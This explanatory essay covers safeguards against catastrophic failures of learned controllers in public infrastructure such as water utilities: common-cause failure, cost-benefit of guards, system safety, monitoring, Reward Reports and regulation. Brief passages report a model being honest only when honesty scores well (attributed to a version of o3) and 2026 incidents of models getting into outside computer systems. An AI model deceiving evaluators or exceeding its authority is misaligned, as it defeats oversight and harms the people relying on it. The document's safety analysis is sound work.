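A catastrophic outcome is a failure so large or irreversible that later good performance cannot make up for it. Contaminated tap water that kills several hundred people would count, even though it wouldn't threaten humanity. Robodebt's false debts built up over four years, and the Australian government could at least repay the money. A system that runs a city's water or electricity could hurt thousands of people in an afternoon, and repaying them would not undo the harm.

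The argument for special protection against such failures has four premises:

- One policy often acts in many places at once, so its errors tend to happen together.
- Some losses are irreversible.
- Training for a high average reward gives rare disasters little weight.
- Tests cannot cover every situation the system will meet.

The conclusion is that protection must not depend on the policy being right.

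### A hundred pumping stations

Suppose a water utility has 100 pumping stations, each with its own operator who makes a serious mistake on one day in 1,000. If the operators' mistakes are independent, five or more stations will fail on the same day about once in 40,000 years. If one learned policy runs every station and makes serious mistakes at the same rate, the average number of failures is unchanged, but all 100 stations fail together about once every three years. Neighbouring stations can cover for one that fails, but when all 100 fail, no working station is left to provide cover.

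In practice the policy would receive different readings at each station, so a mistake might affect only some of them. But a single fault could still affect them all, a danger safety engineers call common cause failure. The safety consultancy Adelard discusses it in *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). Adelard notes that sharing a task among many identical systems may bring little benefit if one fault can disable them all. Training each copy on slightly different data adds some variety, but its effects are unpredictable, and it doesn't help if every copy has the same gap in its requirements.

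The premise about irreversible losses is true of far fewer systems. If water pressure falls too low, dirty groundwater can enter the pipes. The utility can restore the pressure within an hour, but it can't recall water that people have already drunk. A tax office that sends the wrong reminder letter can send a corrected one, so this argument gives it little reason to buy expensive safeguards.

Rare disasters may never occur in training, as the hypothetical motorway pile-up probably would not in 1,000 simulated days. A policy that could cause an outbreak, but doesn't in the simulator, earns the same reward as a harmless one, however large the penalty. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, adds that a reward function tends to combine many dangerous scenarios into one number without anyone spelling them out. Nobody can check that the simulator includes a scenario that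 hasn't been described.

If each of the 100 stations can report ten levels of pressure, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible combinations to test. If the system uses a simple formula, engineers can test a few and infer the rest. Adelard warns that a learned model's output can change abruptly between similar inputs, so two successful tests reveal little about the cases between them. It doubts that any amount of testing could give engineers as much confidence in many learned components as they expect to have in conventional software. This is a judgement by engineers used to nuclear standards rather than a measured result, but the number of combinations supports it.

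Even if all four premises are true, they show only that a policy could be disastrously wrong without anyone knowing. Whether separate protection is worthwhile also depends on how much it costs and how well it works.

### Toasters, reactors and general systems

Bostrom and Yudkowsky distinguish machines built for foreseen situations from systems that must handle unforeseen ones. A toaster's designer plans for bread. If somebody puts cloth in the toaster, it may catch fire, because it contains no representation of its purpose. A nuclear reactor is far more complicated, but its engineers use the same approach. They list what could happen inside it, such as a failed valve or an overheating core, and design the reactor so that none of these events becomes a catastrophe.

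Even the programmers of Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, could not list its moves in advance, because they played chess much worse than it did. They could predict only that its moves would tend to lead to a win. Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that the difficulty is much greater for a general system, which works across many fields. Nobody can check its behaviour in every context, so its developers have to verify what it is trying to do. They add that a check can be trusted only if it would reject an unsafe system.

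Chess was an easy case because its rules define a win exactly and the programmers could count wins. No rule defines a good outcome for a benefits office so precisely. Checking a model's aims is also still unreliable, because a model may be honest only when it expects honesty to score well. The late version of OpenAI's o3 tended to behave this way.

Adelard's approach avoids some of this difficulty because, if every action open to a system is safe, nobody needs to know what the system is trying to do. Adelard gives the example of a robot in an enclosed space. It recommends developing assurance methods for systems with "limited control", such as one that adjusts a single valve, before attempting fully autonomous ones.

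A pump controller is more like the reactor than like the general system. Its engineers can't predict every choice it will make, but they can list what the pumps and valves can do. Nobody can make such a list for a language-model agent with access to email, purchasing and control software. Restricting the agent until every action is safe might make it no longer worth using. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's demand to verify a system's aims therefore matters most for systems that are useful only because they have broad powers.

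### What a guard is worth

In a hypothetical example, a controller saves a water utility £10 million a year in energy costs but has a 1 in 500 chance each year of causing a failure that costs £8 billion. The expected loss is £8 billion ÷ 500, or £16 million a year, which exceeds the savings by £6 million a year.

A guard that costs £2 million a year would cut the chance of failure tenfold, to 1 in 5,000. That would reduce the expected annual loss by £14.4 million, to £1.6 million. After paying for the guard, the utility would be £6.4 million a year better off with the controller than without it.

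Everything depends on the 1 in 500. If p is the yearly chance of failure without the guard, the controller's average benefit in millions of pounds is

without the guard: 10 − 8,000p

with the guard: 10 − 2 − 800p

| Yearly chance of failure without the guard | Benefit without the guard | Benefit with the guard | Best choice on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | −£150 million | −£8 million | Don't use the controller |
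| 1 in 500 | −£6 million | £6.4 million | Use it with the guard |
| 1 in 5,000 | £8.4 million | £7.8 million | Use it without the guard |

The guard pays for itself if the chance of failure is above about 1 in 3,600. If the chance is above 1 in 100, the utility shouldn't run the controller even with the guard.

No utility could measure p accurately by waiting for failures. Ten years without one should give its managers little reassurance, because the chance of such a record is 98% if p is 1 in 500 and still 82% if p is 1 in 50. To be 95% confident that p is below 1 in 3,600, the utility would need nearly 10,800 years without a failure. Pooling the records of 100 utilities would reduce this to 108 years, but only if they all ran the same version of the system. Adelard points out that test results apply only to the version tested, because a change to the data or the training can alter a model's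 behaviour in apparently unrelated situations.

Near misses are more informative. Suppose the guard blocks five dangerous commands in its first year, and engineers judge that each would have had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing the disaster without the guard. That puts p at about 1 in 200. The 1 in 1,000 is still a guess, but engineers can examine five real commands and debate the estimate. The utility could get much of this information before launch by running the controller without connecting it to the pumps, as the I-24 engineers did with their signs.

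The £16 million annual loss is an average. The utility pays nothing in almost every year but might one day face a bill of £8 billion, equal to 800 years of savings. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one such failure is 5.8% without the guard and 0.6% with it. A utility that could not survive the failure, or that puts a higher value on lives than the £8 billion assumes, could sensibly buy the guard even if p were only 1 in 5,000. The protection would then cost it less than £600,000 a year on average.

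Before asking for money, people who want a safety measure should have to describe, step by step, how the controller could cause the loss through actions it can really take. Without that description, a sceptic could fairly object that this reasoning can justify almost any expense, since anyone can multiply a huge loss by a probability that nobody can measure. An engineer can explain how a pump controller could let the pressure fall and contaminate the water, but nobody could explain how a library's book recommendations could cause a mass poisoning.

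### What caution costs

Delay can also lead to deaths. In ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing*, the UK's nuclear regulators recognise that AI could speed up the work of making old nuclear sites less dangerous. Adelard mentions robots that could enter areas too hazardous for people. While a regulator studies such a robot, workers may have to keep doing the job themselves.

Suppose a system would prevent four deaths a year, but a catastrophic failure would kill 1,000 people. Delaying it six months for extra testing would allow two deaths that it would have prevented. If the testing cuts the yearly chance of the catastrophe from 1 in 500 to 1 in 1,000, it saves one life a year on average and makes up for the delay after two years of service. If the chance was only 1 in 50,000, halving it would make up for the delay only after 200 years. The case for waiting therefore depends on the same unknown probability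 as the case for the guard.

Regulators can reduce delay without lowering their standards. ONR (2026) published the findings of a seven-month sandbox in which it worked with industry on how to assure new AI systems. The project covered computer vision and data classification, which are easier to start with than reactor control. In its corporate plan for 2026/27, ONR promised to become "less risk-averse and more open to innovation". This promise from a nuclear regulator suggests that excessive caution has drawbacks, though it doesn't establish that any particular safeguard is excessive.

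Guards also cause failures. A guard may stop a controller that was working correctly, which engineers call a spurious trip. Adelard warns that more spurious trips could cancel out the benefit of an AI system. In the invented calculation, the guard is worth £12.4 million a year after its cost. If each spurious trip costs £500,000, then 25 a year would cancel out that benefit. Operators may also ignore a guard that raises too many false alarms, and then miss a genuine one.

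A different objection is that focusing on catastrophe distracts officials from present harm. In *Understanding AI Safety in Government*, an article for the Canada School of Public Service, Polanska (2024) calls predictions that AI will threaten human existence "speculative and contested" and advises officials to concentrate on present risks, such as privacy breaches, discrimination and wrongful refusals of social security.

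This does not answer the argument about water and power, because a contaminated water supply is a familiar kind of disaster that can happen without superintelligence. Polanska's own examples of present risks include a faulty weather system that fails to predict a dangerous storm. Events since 2024 have also made loss of control look less remote. The 2026 incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models got into outside computer systems are evidence that agents can exceed their authority, but not that AI will end humanity, which is still "contested", as Polanska says.

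The objection is strongest when it concerns money. The £2 million for the guard could instead pay for caseworkers who correct wrongful refusals this year. If the chance of failure is 1 in 500, the guard prevents £7.20 of expected loss for every pound spent, and the caseworkers could be better or worse value than that. If the chance is 1 in 5,000, the guard prevents only 72p per pound, and the caseworkers look much more attractive. Officials don't always have to choose, since removing an agent's power to change payments protects against both everyday and large-scale errors.

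### Start from the hazard

System safety, a branch of engineering that developed around aircraft and other dangerous machinery, lets engineers design protection without first estimating the probability of an accident. Dobbe adapts it to AI from the work of Nancy Leveson, one of its pioneers. Engineers first identify hazards, which are states that would lead to an accident under the worst conditions, and then turn each one into a constraint. For the water utility, the hazard might be pressure below 1.5 bar, and the constraint would be that pressure must never fall below that level.

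Next, the engineers ask whether the system's controller, human or machine, can enforce the constraint. Dobbe's four conditions are that the controller has a goal that includes the constraint, can affect the situation, can observe it, and has a model of how it behaves. A pump controller with no pressure gauge at the far end of the network fails the observation condition, no matter how well its designers trained it.

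Dobbe applies these conditions to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. The risk-classification system used illegitimate inputs, lacked information about how accusations affected families, and had no safeguards. An analysis that began with harm to families would have shown the need for a proper way to contest an accusation.

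Dobbe also criticises AI safety research, including the work of Amodei and colleagues, for concentrating on the technical parts of a system. The criticism is largely fair for public services, where damage often depends on staffing and appeals. But a hazard analysis, like a reward function, can only cover hazards that someone has thought of. Its advantage is that it produces a written list that residents, operators and outside engineers can add to.

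### Measures and the problems they address

| Measure | Problem it addresses | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | One policy makes the same error in many places | The dangerous conditions don't occur during the trial |
| Limits on authority | Losses are irreversible and rare disasters have little weight in training | Actions that are safe separately are harmful together |
| Independent fallback | The policy meets a situation that no test covered | The fallback relies on the same faulty sensors |
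| Monitoring | The policy meets a situation that no test covered | The fault looks like normal operation |
| Rollback | An error appears only after release | The harm has already happened |

**Staged release** means running the new policy at one pumping station, then ten, then all 100. A fault that appears in the first month affects one station instead of 100. But if the fault appears only in a drought that comes once in ten years, a three-month trial has about a 2.5% chance of including one, so the utility might permanently keep a few stations on its old method. It would lose some of the savings, but a fault in the new policy could not directly disable those stations.

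**Limits on authority** work best when they are physical. If the pump that adds chlorine is too small to deliver a dangerous dose, no software error or attacker can make it do so. Limits can also fail in combination. Suppose every station may start its pumps at any time, and each draws 2 megawatts. If electricity becomes cheap at midnight and all 100 stations start at once, they add 200 megawatts of demand to the power grid within seconds, which could overload the local network even though each station stays within its limit. Adelard therefore requires engineers to show that all combinations of permitted settings are safe. Here the utility also needs a limit on the stations' total demand, enforced outside the policy.

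Dobbe recommends letting operators make changes in small steps and see the effects before going further. The utility could likewise let the policy change a pump's speed by at most 5 percentage points every ten minutes. Going from full speed to a stop would then take more than three hours, long enough for someone to notice. An emergency shut-off for burst pipes has to work much faster, so it should bypass the policy and this limit.

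An **independent fallback** can be hard to provide. Adelard observes that agencies use AI for tasks that conventional software can't do well, so they may have no equally good system to switch to. But the fallback can perform worse than the AI as long as it is safe. For example, a fixed pumping timetable wastes energy but keeps water in the pipes.

The fallback also has to be separate from the system it guards. The invented guard cut the chance of failure tenfold because it caught nine in ten dangerous failures. If half of all dangerous failures begin with a false pressure reading and the guard uses the same gauge as the main system, it will miss all of that half and a tenth of the rest, leaving 55% of the risk instead of 10%. The guard's yearly value then falls from £14.4 million to £7.2 million, so a second set of gauges could be worth more than a more sophisticated guard.

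**Monitoring** has to give warning while there is still time to act. Adelard distinguishes the range in which a system normally operates from the wider region in which it remains safe. Suppose a utility's normal pressure is 3 to 5 bar, pressure below 1.5 bar is dangerous, and in a serious failure the pressure falls by 0.1 bar a minute. An alarm at 2 bar gives operators five minutes. If they need 20 minutes, the alarm has to sound at 3.5 bar, which is within the normal range, so it would also go off during normal operation. The utility then has to install an automatic fallback, because no alarm setting gives operators enough time without causing false alarms.

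Some forms of monitoring deserve little trust. Many learned models output a confidence score, but Adelard warns against treating it as a probability. It also advises against relying heavily on software designed to detect unfamiliar inputs. A stronger method is to check the policy's plan before using it. The utility could use the policy to generate the next day's pumping schedule, then test that schedule on a conventional model of the pipes. Even many bad schedules would do no harm as long as the model rejected them. This doesn't work for decisions that have to take effect within seconds.

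**Rollback** requires a working older version, staff who know how to use it, and a record of what changed. In a water system, it prevents further harm but can't reverse an outbreak. Repairing a learned policy is also harder than repairing ordinary software, because retraining it to correct one fault may create others elsewhere. Engineers therefore have to repeat all the tests before they put it back into service.

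All of these measures weaken over time. Dobbe cites the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who found that organisations tend to drift towards greater risk, especially under pressure to cut costs. After a few spurious trips, a manager might lower the alarm threshold from 2 bar to 1.7, leaving operators two minutes to respond instead of five. The utility should therefore track warning signs such as disabled alarms, changed thresholds and postponed tests. It is also more likely to hear about problems if it doesn't punish staff who report them.

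### Reward Reports

Outsiders can judge these protections only if they know what the system is trained to maximise. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) proposes that designers of RL systems publish a Reward Report explaining their choices. The report would set out what feedback the system receives, which performance measures the designers considered, and why they chose its states, actions and rewards. It would also state what should lead them to revise the report.

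The researchers argue that the main risks of RL come from how designers specify the task, whereas most oversight of machine learning examines outputs. They call the reports "living documents" because designers have to update them as they learn how the system performs and how its surroundings change. They want the reports to become part of outside oversight and continuous monitoring wherever RL is used in safety-critical settings. One of their open questions is whether an electric utility that uses RL could respond appropriately as energy consumption shifts.

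A Reward Report for the pump controller might state that the reward is minus the cost of energy, that it does not account for contamination, and that a separate guard keeps the pressure above 1.5 bar. It might also require a review whenever the guard blocks more than two commands in a month. A public health officer could read this without understanding neural networks and ask why the pressure limit is not higher.

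The report would not prevent a failure by itself, and whoever writes it may leave out the same things they forgot to put in the reward. Readers can sometimes notice such gaps, as they could have with the pedestrians at the hypothetical junction. The proposal also works poorly for ministries that buy language models, since only the vendor knows what the model's training rewarded. A ministry could require a similar report from the vendor before buying, though a small ministry might lack the bargaining power.

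### What the rules require

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness. If a system keeps learning in service, its developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence its later inputs. They must also take appropriate measures against data poisoning and against inputs designed to cause mistakes. The article does not set a maximum probability of failure, so providers and regulators must still decide what is "appropriate" for a water supply.

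These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| High-risk systems | Date |
|---|---|
| Systems for the sensitive uses listed in the Act | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems covered through EU product-safety law | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

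The National Law Review lists critical infrastructure among the uses with the 2027 date. Systems in service by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A city that installs a high-risk system in November 2027 could therefore run it for almost three years before Article 15 applies.

The 2026 regulation also changed the definition of a safety component, which helps determine whether a system counts as high-risk. According to the regulation's introductory text, a system that only optimises performance or improves efficiency does not perform a safety function. But the definition also includes any component whose failure "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". If a fault in a pump controller could contaminate the water, a supplier should not be able to exempt it just by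 describing it as an energy-saving tool. Regulators will need to consider the effects of a system's failure as well as its intended purpose.

In its playbook, the UK Government (2025) tells public bodies to have people validate high-risk decisions influenced by AI and to plan how they will intervene. If a system has to respond too quickly for human review, they should keep control through full testing before launch and regular checks afterwards. They should also monitor for drift, a gradual decline in performance as conditions change, and know how to close the system down securely. Central government departments must publish records of the algorithmic tools they use in decisions. These instructions are sensible, but the playbook has little guidance on how to judge whether a rare disaster is unlikely enough to accept.

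On 3 December 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2025) announced joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate's *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* warns operators of essential services about models that drift and AI that bypasses safety processes. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence* lists agencies from the UK, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand among the other partners.

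WaterISAC's *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025) passed the guidance on to water utilities the next day and noted that attackers increasingly target industrial control systems. The guidance is not binding, so each utility must decide which safeguards to pay for.
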